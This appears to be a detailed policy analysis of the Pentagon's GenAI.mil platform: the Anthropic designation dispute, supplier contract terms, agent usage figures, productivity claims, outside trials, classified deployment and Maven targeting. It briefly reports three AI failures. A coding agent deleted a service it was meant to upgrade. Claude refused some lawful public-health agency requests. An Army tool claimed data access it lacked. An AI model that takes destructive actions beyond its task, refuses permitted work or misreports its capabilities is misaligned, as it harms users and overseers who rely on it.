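The two courts disagree more about motive than about the law. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but he found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

There is evidence for both judges' views. Hegseth's ultimatum made the designation depend on whether Anthropic signed, which supports Katsas. But Anthropic's refusal of a contract term can't explain why Hegseth tried to stop a defense contractor from using Claude in unrelated commercial work. That looks much more like punishment, and it was at issue in Lin's case but not in Katsas's. It seems quite possible that the department dropped Claude because of the contract and imposed the wider ban out of anger.

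On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. A rehearing would take months, and the designation would probably stay in force during that time.

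By early December, neither side appeared to have announced a settlement, and Claude had not joined GenAI.mil. The government as a whole has been less strict. In April, Anthropic offered agencies a new model, Mythos, for cyber defense, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. At least one of the department's agencies apparently considered Anthropic reliable enough for security work, despite what the department's lawyers had argued about trust.

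### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors that "have never raised" such concerns. The limited public evidence is consistent with this. OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that its models on GenAI.mil would support "all lawful uses". Google and xAI do not seem to have published the usage terms of their GenAI.mil contracts, so outsiders cannot compare the wording. But Hegseth set a deadline of 8 July for putting the clause into all AI contracts. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform after that date and Gemini has stayed, so all three companies have probably agreed to it.

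OpenAI may have negotiated something more in a separate agreement with the Pentagon, which it announced on the day the department broke with Anthropic. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival hours after losing the government's business, so his verdict deserves somewhat less weight.

Even if a company accepts the clause, its model may still refuse some lawful requests because of its training, since the contract only settles what the customer may ask for. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

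Anthropic lost its place over two limits that were only promises in a contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see whether the department kept them. In daily use, a refusal built into a rival's model could restrict a soldier more than these limits did.

Some Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed one, so opinion in the military and at the rival companies is more divided than it appears from the contracts.

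### Avoiding dependence on one supplier

On the day ChatGPT and Grok arrived, a department official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". The break with Anthropic had worked against that aim on GenAI.mil. Because Claude had IL5 approval, it might have become the site's second model well before the end of August, though the department would still have had to connect it.

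The dispute also supports the case for having several suppliers. The department needed months to remove Claude from systems that relied on it, and Hegseth could threaten to drop Claude only because he had other suppliers to turn to. Three companies on GenAI.mil now give staff a fallback if one has an outage, raises its prices or falls behind.

They offer less protection against a dispute over terms. Suppliers now know that if they object to a future demand, the department may do more than cancel their contracts, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. Some companies may give in, while others may decide that military work isn't worth the risk to the rest of their business. If enough of them turn down the work, the department will have fewer suppliers to switch between.

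## Staff work and agents: what the platform is used for

The work staff describe doing on GenAI.mil is mostly paperwork, whereas the dispute over Claude was about weapons and surveillance. In the first weeks, people told DefenseScoop they used the platform for emails, memorandums, award packages, performance reviews and written orders. The corporal who drafted operating procedures and the reservist who drafted training plans did similar work.

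Language models are well suited to drafting award packages. A supervisor has to turn notes on what a sergeant did over the past year into a citation in the expected style. The model supplies the wording, and the supervisor can check the draft in a few minutes because they watched the sergeant do the work.

Contracting papers are harder to check. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Gemini for Government*, a post on Google's blog, that teams were using Gemini for first drafts of white papers and acquisition frameworks. DefenseScoop pictured a contracting officer at Fort Hood, Texas, who uses generative AI to streamline contract support. The officer can catch a wrongly cited clause only by comparing the draft with the regulations, which may take as long as writing the paragraph would have. So the time saved depends a good deal on how well the user knows the subject.

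Outsiders have to rely on interviews, officials' remarks and the supplier's publicity to learn how the platform is used. Other federal agencies file inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO, Congress's audit agency, noted in a report on generative AI.

### Building an agent

On 10 March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which staff use to build agents. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents can carry out several steps in a row, draw on various data sources and be available to a whole team. DefenseScoop reported that staff can also use a few ready-made agents.

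Highland, in *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, describes an example from a training session in July at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. The instructors showed how to make an agent that answers questions from a single official document, such as the Air Force's rules on dress and appearance. A supervisor could build it roughly like this:

1. The supervisor opens Agent Designer and describes the job in ordinary English: answer the squadron's questions about uniforms.
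2. Agent Designer, which works like a chatbot, helps the supervisor pin down what the agent should do and then builds it.
3. The supervisor tightens the instructions. The agent should answer only from the attached rules, give the paragraph number, and admit when the rules don't cover a question.
4. The supervisor attaches the current edition of the rules.
5. The supervisor tests the agent on questions with known answers, including one that turns on an exception and one that the rules don't address.
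6. The supervisor shares it with the squadron.

An airman can then ask whether a certain backpack is allowed with a certain uniform and get an answer with a paragraph number to look up. A supervisor in a hurry could probably skip the tightening and testing and still produce something that looks finished.

Highland argues that such agents would make answers more consistent. A supervisor may now interpret a long document differently from the squadron next door, while an agent would "ideally" give everyone the same sourced answer. But that works only if both squadrons use the same agent. If each builds its own, they may give their agents different instructions or even different editions of the rules. When the Air Force revises a document, as it recently did with its fitness standards, an agent with the old file attached will keep giving the old answer until somebody replaces the file, and the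 agent's builder may have moved to another base by then.

A central office could avoid most of this by maintaining one official agent for each important regulation. In April, Glassman said the CDAO had started to release its own agents, according to DefenseScoop.

Breaking Defense's report on the new agents cited alarming failures elsewhere, including an Amazon coding agent that reportedly deleted a service it was supposed to upgrade, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent can do that kind of damage only if it can change other systems. The uniform agent returns text, and the official who complained to Vincent in September could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or other software. For now, then, the main risk is that someone believes a wrong document. The risk will grow if the department connects agents to the systems staff use to pay bills or order parts.

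### How many agents, and how much use

On 30 June Stanley said that users had built more than 100,000 agents. A week earlier his office, the CDAO, had written that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands". Both statements can be true, but a speaker who had the larger figure would normally use it.

An official had told Breaking Defense that the count was 103,000 in mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, which works out to at least 20,000 new agents a week. At that pace the total would have reached about 300,000 by late June. The CDAO may well have been right, and Stanley may have been repeating a number from April. Alternatively, users may have built agents more slowly after the first rush, and the CDAO's notice may have overstated the total. In September Harper still gave 100,000, an official's figure from earlier in the year.

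The number of sessions, or single uses of an agent, is more informative. CDO Magazine reported 870,000 sessions in May, which works out at fewer than nine per agent if there were 100,000 agents, and fewer still if there were more. That count was probably several weeks old, but the official's 1.1 million for mid-April gives nearly the same result:

$$\frac{1{,}100{,}000 \text{ sessions}}{103{,}000 \text{ agents}} \approx 10.7 \text{ sessions per agent since launch}$$

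Some of those sessions must have been builders testing their own work. If each builder ran three tests, those would make up more than a quarter of the total. The 1.1 million sessions in five weeks average 220,000 a week, but the official gave a weekly rate of 180,000, so use had apparently already dropped a little from its early peak.

The average also overstates how much the typical agent is used, because a few popular ones can have thousands of sessions a week. If 100 agents had 1,000 sessions each, they would account for 100,000 of the 180,000 weekly sessions, and the other 103,000 or so agents would average less than one each. Most agents are probably experiments that their makers tried a few times and forgot. Idle agents cost very little and their makers may have learned something, but they make the total number of agents a measure of how easy agents are to build. The number that more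 than one person had used in the past month would be a much better guide to their value.

According to the official, popular agents include those that draft after-action reports, which record what a unit learned from an exercise or operation, and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Other agents describe images or analyse financial data.

By September Stanley was talking less about totals. At the conference Harper covered, he said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents. He was also worried about computing capacity and wanted models of the right size for each job. An agent that answers questions about backpacks doesn't need the largest model available, so many of the agents on GenAI.mil could presumably run on smaller ones.

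### From 200 hours to five

In June, at the same event where he said that 1.5 million people used AI every day, Michael claimed that the tool could draft in five hours a yearly report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. In the Hudson Institute's transcript, *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), he speaks as a staff member who owes Congress the report and loads "all the papers" into the tool.

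Michael did not name the report or the office, or say who timed the work or whether the five hours include checking the draft. He said the department does case studies of how people use the site, but it does not appear to have published any that would support the figure.

Michael's wording suggests that the five hours cover only part of the job. Someone has to obtain the papers before anyone can load them, and a report to Congress normally needs figures from several offices and approval from several superiors. Writing takes perhaps 60 of the 200 hours. A model that cut the writing to five hours would reduce the whole job to 145, a saving of more than a quarter. That would be a very good result for an office tool, but far less than the 97.5% saving that Michael's numbers imply.

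Even if he was right about every report, the total time saved would be small. Rogelberg cites GAO data showing that the number of reports Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Saving 195 hours on each of 1,400 reports would free 273,000 hours a year, or about 137 full-time jobs in a workforce of some 3 million. If GenAI.mil saves the department a lot of time, most of it must come from small gains on ordinary tasks.

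Glassman had told a similar story in April, about a short-staffed team that he instructed to use GenAI.mil for a report to Congress. About a week later the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. He did not identify the report, and the team was praising its own work to a senior official who was keen on the tool. Still, the story points to a real use. The department had lost staff through its resignation programme, and without AI the team may have finished the report late.

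He also warned that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with word processors. He has a point that small savings spread over a million people are hard to measure, but an office could test the tool on individual reports. It could log the hours for 20 reports, half written with the tool, and have someone outside the team grade them without knowing which were which. In his January memorandum, Hegseth asked for measures of "mission impact" as well as usage, so the department has its own reason to run such a test.

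In its notice of 23 June, the CDAO repeats the department's unsupported claim from May that tasks had been cut from months to days. It also says that GAMECHANGER, the policy search engine, often cuts research from months to hours. The second claim is more specific, but the search engine existed before it moved to GenAI.mil, so that saving can't be attributed to the new platform.

### Audits and Congress

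GAO, the inspector general, the military services and outside researchers do not appear to have published an independent evaluation of GenAI.mil as of early December 2026. Some official reviews cover related subjects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how federal agencies buy AI and urged them to collect lessons from past purchases, but that advice concerns contracts rather than what staff achieve with the tools.

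On 29 June, the day before Stanley's talk, the department's inspector general announced a review of AI policy in a memorandum, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026). The review will check the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports. One, from November 2024, concerned how well the CDAO governed and bought AI, and the others dealt with language technology in intelligence agencies, quantum technology and the Maven system. GenAI.mil is not among the subjects, though the inspector general reserved the option to change the scope.

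The Pentagon is not unusual in this. *Generative AI experimentation in government*, a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that few governments systematically measure the performance or impact of generative AI. The paper proposes a framework for doing so, whose headings include performance and usability. But the department has more reason than most to find out whether the tool works, because it has told its entire workforce to use it.

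Congress has shown more interest in getting AI into the department than in measuring the results. At a Senate hearing on 19 May (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026), Michael presented the site as a success because 1.4 million people had used it. In their opening statements, the subcommittee's two leaders, Joni Ernst and Elissa Slotkin, asked about access to the best American models and spoke of the race with China, but neither mentioned what staff were gaining from the chatbots.

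The House version of the fiscal 2026 defense act would have required the department to set up between 2 and 12 generative AI efforts, but the final act left this out, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. An outline from the House Armed Services Committee also included a section on adding AI to the annual cybersecurity training. On 4 June, the committee approved a fiscal 2027 bill with further AI provisions, MeriTalk reported. None of these measures appears to have led to a requirement that the department evaluate GenAI.mil. Warren's July letter about the usage figures addressed the issue more directly than most of what Congress has done.

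### What trials in other offices found

Researchers have tested similar tools with government staff elsewhere. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with the Colorado office that decides unemployment benefit claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official handling the claim has to send them questions. The researchers built a system in which one model suggested topics and a second drafted the questions, which the official could edit.

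They then compared three ways of writing the questions for real past claims: the model alone, officials with the model, and officials without it. The office's quality reviewers scored the results, and the researchers recorded the time taken. The officials liked the system, and the questions were substantially better than those in the historical files. But officials with the model were no better or faster than those without it. The only possible gain was that the work of officials with the model varied less from person to person.

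The control group must therefore also have beaten the historical files. Perhaps its members took more care because they knew someone would grade them, or perhaps they had fewer interruptions than usual. An agency that had relied on satisfied users and a comparison with past work, the same kinds of evidence that Michael and Glassman rely on, would have concluded that the AI was a great success.

That lesson about method applies to GenAI.mil better than the finding of no benefit does. To protect claimants' data, the study used open models that could run inside the state's own secure system, and these were much weaker than Gemini's current models. Writing questions for claimants is also a narrow skill that experienced officials already have, so they have less to gain than a corporal who has never written an operating procedure.

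A pre-registered experiment at Ireland's central bank, in which the researchers fixed their methods in advance, tested tasks closer to the Pentagon's staff work. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that staff with AI gave answers of 17% higher quality on a document comprehension task, but the evidence was mixed across that task and a data analysis task. An officer might therefore expect more help from Gemini with summarising a policy than with analysing a budget, though the models have improved since.

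The largest related study is less rigorous but covers ordinary office work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave 3,549 head-office staff six months' access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other programs. DWP (2026) then compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those of 2,535 colleagues who didn't have it, adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, with the biggest gains in searching for information and writing emails. Users also rated the quality of their work higher, but stressed that drafts needed editing.

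The evaluators acknowledge that the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, that nobody measured their work beforehand, and that staff estimated all the time savings themselves. An earlier, larger British experiment, which had no comparison group, put the saving at 26 minutes. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that in a third experiment, at the Department for Business and Trade, most users saved some time but certain tasks took longer with the tool, and the evaluators found no evidence of higher productivity.

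If Mazol's half a million power users each saved 19 minutes a day, together they would save about 158,000 hours a day, the work of nearly 20,000 people on eight-hour days. That is roughly 145 times the saving from all the reports to Congress on Michael's figures. This is only an illustration, since Copilot sits inside the user's email program and GenAI.mil doesn't, so the saving on emails may be smaller, while stronger models may increase the saving on longer documents. Still, minutes saved per person are a more sensible measure for the department than the occasional spectacular report.

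It should also compare GenAI.mil with what staff would have done without it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) surveyed public sector workers in several countries and found that 68% had used generative AI at work. In the EU the share was 65%, although only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. DefenseScoop's interviewees said that some Pentagon staff, too, already used public chatbots for paperwork. GenAI.mil may have done little to change how fast those staff work.

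### Who checks the draft

Whoever uses the model is responsible for the result. The instructors at Tinker told airmen that they remained accountable for verifying what the tools produced, and that commanders kept the authority to decide. Breaking Defense also stressed that agents only draft, and that a person is supposed to review the text before submitting it. The Marine Corps had included the same duty in its January rules.

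Checking a draft, though, could take longer than the five hours Michael allowed for the whole job. A report to Congress might easily contain 150 figures, dates and factual claims, and at three minutes each, tracing them to their sources would take seven and a half hours. An office could still finish in five if its staff knew the material well or if the tool linked each claim to a source passage. Otherwise it would have to check less, which is tempting when the draft reads well.

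At the Hudson Institute event, interviewer Dan Patt asked Michael about hallucinations and about staff who outsource their work to the model. Michael replied that there are "risks in everything" and pointed to the training and the written policies. He said AI is "not that different" from a web browser, which staff can use to search for things the department doesn't want them to, so the department has policies against that.

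Michael's comparison with a browser deals with misuse, but Patt had asked about mistakes. A browser displays a page whose author the reader can usually identify, while a language model composes new text in which a made-up figure looks just like a real one. A policy on what staff may search for does not address this problem. The comparison is fairer as a point about responsibility, because an officer who copied a wrong number from a website would not be excused for blaming the browser.

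He also said he was talking about "the average employee" and not about warfighters in Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. His relaxed attitude is reasonable for a job description, but the line between office work and military work is less clear on GenAI.mil, where staff estimates for operations are among the most popular uses of agents. People who spoke to DefenseScoop in December asked what would happen if AI made a mistake in a weather analysis for a drone flight, nobody caught it and someone was hurt. Under the rule, whoever used the tool is to blame, even if that person had no practical way to spot the error.

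Some of the same people worried that troops would no longer learn to do these tasks themselves. That would also make the platform's output harder to check, because a lieutenant who has never written a staff estimate will struggle to notice what is missing from one.

A person who uses a shared agent may not know how its builder instructed it or whether anyone tested it. The Army had a related problem with VECTOR, an AI tool that a soldier had made on another platform to help troops prepare for promotion boards. VECTOR was advertised as offering insights from historic promotion data, but the Army said the tool did not have access to the sensitive data claimed and withdrew it for a compliance review, DefenseScoop reported. Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, still called it an example of the innovation the service wanted. He may be right, but soldiers could have based career decisions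 on what the tool told them.

In April, Robert Malpass, a deputy to Stanley, praised the department's testers for working "tirelessly" on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI workflows. They could test the few hundred agents that account for most of the use and mark them as tested for staff, since they cannot test all 100,000 one by one.

### Training and the task force

Michael also pointed to training in his answer to Patt. He said the 50,000 people who had signed up had taken an hour-long session with Google, and others were on a waiting list. That number is equal to about 3% of the users he claimed, or a tenth of Mazol's count of power users. An hour is enough to learn how to write a clear request and why to check the answer, but it is probably too short to teach a budget officer how to test an agent.

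Demand is clearly strong. At Tinker, latecomers stood along the walls of a full ballroom, and the two smaller sessions on prompts, agents and how models behave also overflowed. A Google representative called the event the company's best-attended in-person training workshop for the department so far. One young officer who runs a budget office came to learn how to use agents and, in the officer's words, "buy myself some serious time back".

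The obstacle is the supply of training. Stanley had reported 30,000 people trained in mid-May, a month before Michael gave his figure. If the two men were counting the same thing, the department was training about 20,000 more people a month and would need nearly seven years to reach the rest of its 1.7 million users. Many of them may not need a course. In the British trial, most people taught themselves by trial and error or with colleagues' help, although they wanted short reference guides and training designed for their own jobs.

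Google and the CDAO together provide much of the Pentagon's training. Google knows its product best, but it also benefits from heavier use. Its instructors at Tinker seem to have been direct about the need to verify outputs. A session on when not to use the tool would serve the company's interests less, and the department could teach that one itself.

The GenAI.mil Task Force offers more intensive help. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) reported in May that the CDAO had set it up as a 180-day pilot to place technical experts inside operational units. Two captains lead it: Anthony McHugh of the Air Force, who has worked as an operations research analyst, and Ryan Hetrick of the Army, who came from a cyber unit. By 1 July, according to Collins, they were streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and its parent headquarters, the XVIII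 Airborne Corps.

An expert who sits with a unit can see which form takes all afternoon and build an agent for it, which no hour-long course can do. But the approach is expensive, and the task force can reach only a tiny share of users directly. The CDAO said that the experts would also support battlefield decision-making. GenAI.mil can't hold classified plans, so its contribution there must be limited to unclassified work such as training schedules or supply requests. The 82nd has also built a tool on other Army platforms, so GenAI.mil won't account for every improvement in the division.

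The pilot's 180 days, counted from the announcement on 20 May, ended in mid-November. The task force was in a good position to compare how long the same job took in units with and without its help, but the CDAO does not appear to have published any results by early December.

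## The plan to put the models on classified networks

In June, when GenAI.mil handled only unclassified work, Stanley said he was "looking at" taking it to higher classification levels. By September, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary, sounded surer. Harper quotes him as saying the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programs. Mazol gave no date in those remarks.

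Some commercial models were already on classified networks when he spoke, but they worked inside other software such as Maven, the battlefield command system. GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a chat site for anyone with a government login. The department could put models on every classified network without offering the site there, and officials often don't make clear which they mean.

### Why each network needs its own copy

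SIPRNet carries information classified up to Secret. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret material and mainly serves people who work with intelligence. Special access programs are projects so sensitive that even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval for each one. Their files usually sit on a small closed system.

When someone asks the public ChatGPT a question, the text travels over the internet to a data center where the model runs. A question typed on SIPRNet or JWICS can't leave for the internet, so the model has to run inside the classified network. The supplier hands over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, along with the software that runs them. Staff check the files for tampering, carry them into a building approved for the network's classification level and load them onto servers there.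 They then connect the model to the network's logins and documents, and security officials test the result.

Staff have to repeat all of this for JWICS, for each special access program that wants a model, and for every new version. A same-day update like Google's on GenAI.mil would hardly be possible on a closed network, and Hegseth's 30-day target would be much harder to meet. Users would also lose live web search.

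Document search is harder too. A clearance gives a person access to the network, but not to every file on it. If an analyst asks about a port, the search software has to remove any passage the analyst isn't allowed to read before passing the results to the model, because a model can't be relied on to withhold text it has been given. Training a model on secret files is riskier still, because the information ends up spread through the model's weights, where no filter can hide it from one user and show it to another.

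### The agreements of 1 May

The department announced agreements with seven companies on the morning of 1 May and added Oracle a few hours later. Martin (2026) counts only the first seven in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. All eight companies' products are approved for IL6 and IL7, meaning Secret and above. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details. The department did not disclose what it would pay them, if anything.

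It did not list what each company would supply either. Michael told CNBC that there were three kinds of supplier: open-source developers, companies with proprietary models, and "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS". The table sorts the other companies by their main business, so those entries are informed guesses.

| Company | Probable contribution | What was known by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
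| OpenAI | ChatGPT's models | Made its own agreement with the department in late February |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Grok's models | xAI had a deal for classified systems in February |
| Google | Gemini's models, perhaps cloud services | Its contract has wording on surveillance and weapons |
| Reflection | Open models | Had not publicly released a model |
| NVIDIA | Chips and software, perhaps open models | Backs Reflection |
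| Microsoft | Cloud infrastructure | Named by Michael |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud infrastructure | Named by Michael |
| Oracle | Cloud infrastructure | Joined hours after the others |

Unlike the other companies chosen, Reflection had no public model. In her July letter, Warren (2026) asked why the department had chosen it, and by what criteria. The question is reasonable because outsiders could not test what the department was buying. But there is a good case for open models in general. If the department held the weights, it could run and adapt a model without asking the supplier, which would have spared it much of the trouble over Claude.

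The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", a term close to the clause that Anthropic refused. Google's contract, as quoted by SOAA, also records an agreement that the military "should not" use the system for mass surveillance inside the United States, or to run autonomous weapons or choose their targets, unless people supervise and control it to an "appropriate" degree.

This wording covers the same two subjects as Anthropic's limits but is much weaker. "Should not" is softer than "shall not", and the contract wording SOAA quotes does not define how much oversight is appropriate. On weapons, it adds little to the department's directive, which already requires that weapon systems let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Unlike the directive, however, the contract can't be changed without Google's consent.

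Warren also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the department had offered any of them language it had refused to give Anthropic. Outsiders can't answer either question without the full contracts.

### What was running by December

The Army's CamoGPT was working on SIPRNet before GenAI.mil existed. It can process Secret material there, without web access, according to SOAA. Claude was also on classified networks, as part of the tools Palantir supplies for Maven.

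Most of the department's effort in 2026 seems to have gone into replacing Claude. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that its users had tried both ChatGPT and Grok. Michael did not say in those remarks what the 90% measured. It could be users, contracts or pieces of software, and the remaining 10% might include the hardest cases. Officials do not appear to have confirmed since then that the move is finished.

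Frontier models were running on classified networks by the autumn, but GenAI.mil, as far as the public record shows, was not. On 22 September Mazol was still describing this as a future step, and the department appears not to have announced a Secret or Top Secret version by early December. It could have opened one quietly, but its officials have publicised nearly every other milestone of the site, so a classified version probably isn't ready.

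The May agreements may have been a step towards this plan. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the department had previously deployed OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools for military scenarios, and that the new agreement allowed their use to expand to everyday operations. Those operations would include a classified version of the office work done on GenAI.mil. However, the department's announcement emphasised "warfighter decision-making", and it is unclear how much weight either description deserves.

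### What changes when the material is secret

An officer can use GenAI.mil to write a staff estimate for an exercise or for disaster relief from unclassified facts. On SIPRNet, the same officer could attach the real plan, with its units, routes and dates, and ask the model what is missing. That would be military planning, even though the task and the tool look the same. Summarising a stack of documents on JWICS would often be intelligence analysis.

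Errors matter more in such work. If an analyst asks for a summary of 40 reports about a harbour and the model confuses two ships with similar names, the summary could put a missile boat at a pier where a ferry is docked. That mistake could send a patrol to the wrong place or put civilians at risk, which is worse than the embarrassment caused by an invented sentence in an award citation. The analyst can catch it by reading the reports, but that takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

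A closed network protects well against outside hackers and against a supplier that wants to read the prompts, but less well against insiders. An insider stealing secrets would once have had to find and open hundreds of files, which takes time and leaves a trail. A chatbot with broad search could collect the important parts in an afternoon. The department can watch for this by logging every prompt, but it would have to distinguish theft from ordinary research.

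Classified networks also make it harder for the public to check how well the models work. Much of what is known about GenAI.mil's early faults comes from staff who talked to reporters about unclassified work. People who describe a fault in a classified system risk losing their clearance or being prosecuted. Inspectors general and members of Congress can still investigate, but they may have to keep their findings secret.

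In November, Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who runs the Maven program. An anonymous source said that Col. Molly Solsbury, whose appointment DefenseScoop had reported in August, no longer ran it. "Who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail", said Savan Kong, the department's first chief experience officer. Naming the director would reveal nothing about operations, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the name.

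### Maven and Agent Network

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines data from many military and intelligence sources for commanders and speeds up targeting. Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He attributed the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran that began on 28 February. Maven has about 6% as many users as GenAI.mil, but they do far more consequential work.

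Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg also ordered that Maven become a program of record, an established program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. Maven's contract ceiling had already risen above $1 billion in 2025. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the Marine Corps had wider licensing for the software from 1 October.

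Agent Network, another of Hegseth's "pace-setting projects", is for battle management and targeting. Edwards reported that the department launched it days before Stanley's talk in June, to shorten the time between an intelligence discovery and a commander's decision. Apart from the name, it is unrelated to the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, which draft documents and answer questions.

GenAI.mil is meant for office work and the other two for the battlefield, but Maven is taking on office work too. Edwards said it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, and Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Stanley's reason for this is sensible, since a long war depends on supplies. He told the September conference that the department was good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting them to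 its supply chains.

If Maven already offers ChatGPT and Grok on classified networks and also handles budgets, the department may not need a full copy of GenAI.mil there. Extending Maven could be quicker, but it would put ordinary paperwork in the same system as targeting and make the department more dependent on Palantir just as it was trying to avoid relying on one model supplier.

### Are target lists "independent of AI"?

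At the Hudson Institute in June, Michael said that a very sophisticated group of people was still drawing up target lists "independent of AI". AI could then help decide when to strike a target "that someone else has selected", taking account of the weather and the positions of American and allied forces, DefenseScoop reported.

Other officials have described a larger role. In March Adm. Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, credited AI with sifting "vast amounts of data in seconds", after which people decided which targets to engage, as SOAA recounts. In that description the software does its work before anyone chooses. In September Stanley told the conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days:

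$$\frac{13{,}000 \text{ targets}}{38 \text{ days}} \approx 342 \text{ a day, or one about every four minutes}$$

Michael could still be right about many of them. Military planners prepare lists for possible wars years ahead, and a group of specialists could have chosen thousands of fixed sites, such as air bases, before the first strike. But a missile launcher that moves every night can't be on an old list. Someone has to find it in new images and signals, which is the kind of sifting Cooper described.

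The accounts also depend on what counts as selecting a target. If software searches 10,000 images and flags 200, and an analyst picks 20 of those, an official can truthfully say that a human selected every target. But the software filtered out 9,800 images that the analyst never saw, and any error in how it labels buildings carries over to the 200. That process could fairly be described as "decided by a person", but not as "independent of AI".

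These accounts all come from officials, and none includes an explanation of how staff chose a particular target. Warren asked whether the department uses AI "at any stage" of target selection and how it checks the accuracy of the tools' output. Answers to those questions would be much more informative than another statement that a human makes the final decision.

### The shortage of computing power

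Officials say that computing power limits the plan. Models run on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and a closed network can't use outside chips when demand rises. Suppose the Secret network needs 100 servers at its busiest hour, the Top Secret network 40, and a few special access programs 20 between them. The department would have to buy 160 servers, whereas 120 might be enough if the networks could share them and were busiest at different hours.

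Michael used the air gap to argue for dedicated data centers. He said in June that Secret and Top Secret work needs a cloud that is "bespoke" and "only usable by us", so the Pentagon can't simply wait for commercial companies to build enough for everyone. Mazol added in September that the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centers.

This is a strong argument for separate machines but a weaker one for owning them. Microsoft already sells an IL6 cloud on dedicated hardware, and the May agreements covered both Microsoft and Amazon. Mazol wants centers that the government owns and contractors operate, plus computing power in important regions and in containers that can travel with troops. Ownership would protect the department if a cloud company raised its prices or objected to how the department used its service, but it would also leave the department with chips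 that become outdated within a few years.

The department asked for $29.5 billion for this in fiscal 2027 under the name AI Arsenal. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the money would pay for several data centers built to the standard for highly sensitive intelligence, and for their first GPUs and supercomputers. Officials want to replace "scattered clusters" of chips with a single planned system. The request is about 37 times the combined ceiling of the four contracts from July 2025, but it would cover more than a classified GenAI.mil, since battle management, threat detection and logistics would use the same machines.

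### What Congress did with the request

AI Arsenal's prospects depended heavily on how the administration chose to fund it. Congress provides most defense money as discretionary funding, through annual appropriations bills. For fiscal 2027, the department requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding and another $350 billion in mandatory funding through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures with a simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion of the mandatory request under next-generation technology and autonomy.

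At least part of the AI infrastructure depended entirely on mandatory funds. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a new budget line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" with $4.2 billion in mandatory funds and no discretionary funds. This line is probably part of AI Arsenal.

The department's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said in April that mandatory money suited one-time increases and gave more flexibility over when to spend it. That fits data centers, which take years to build. But the Congressional Research Service notes that under reconciliation the armed services committees, not the appropriations committees, write the defense provisions. Appropriators had little reason to like that arrangement. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, told Air Force officials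 in April that he would put priority needs in the base budget or a supplemental bill.

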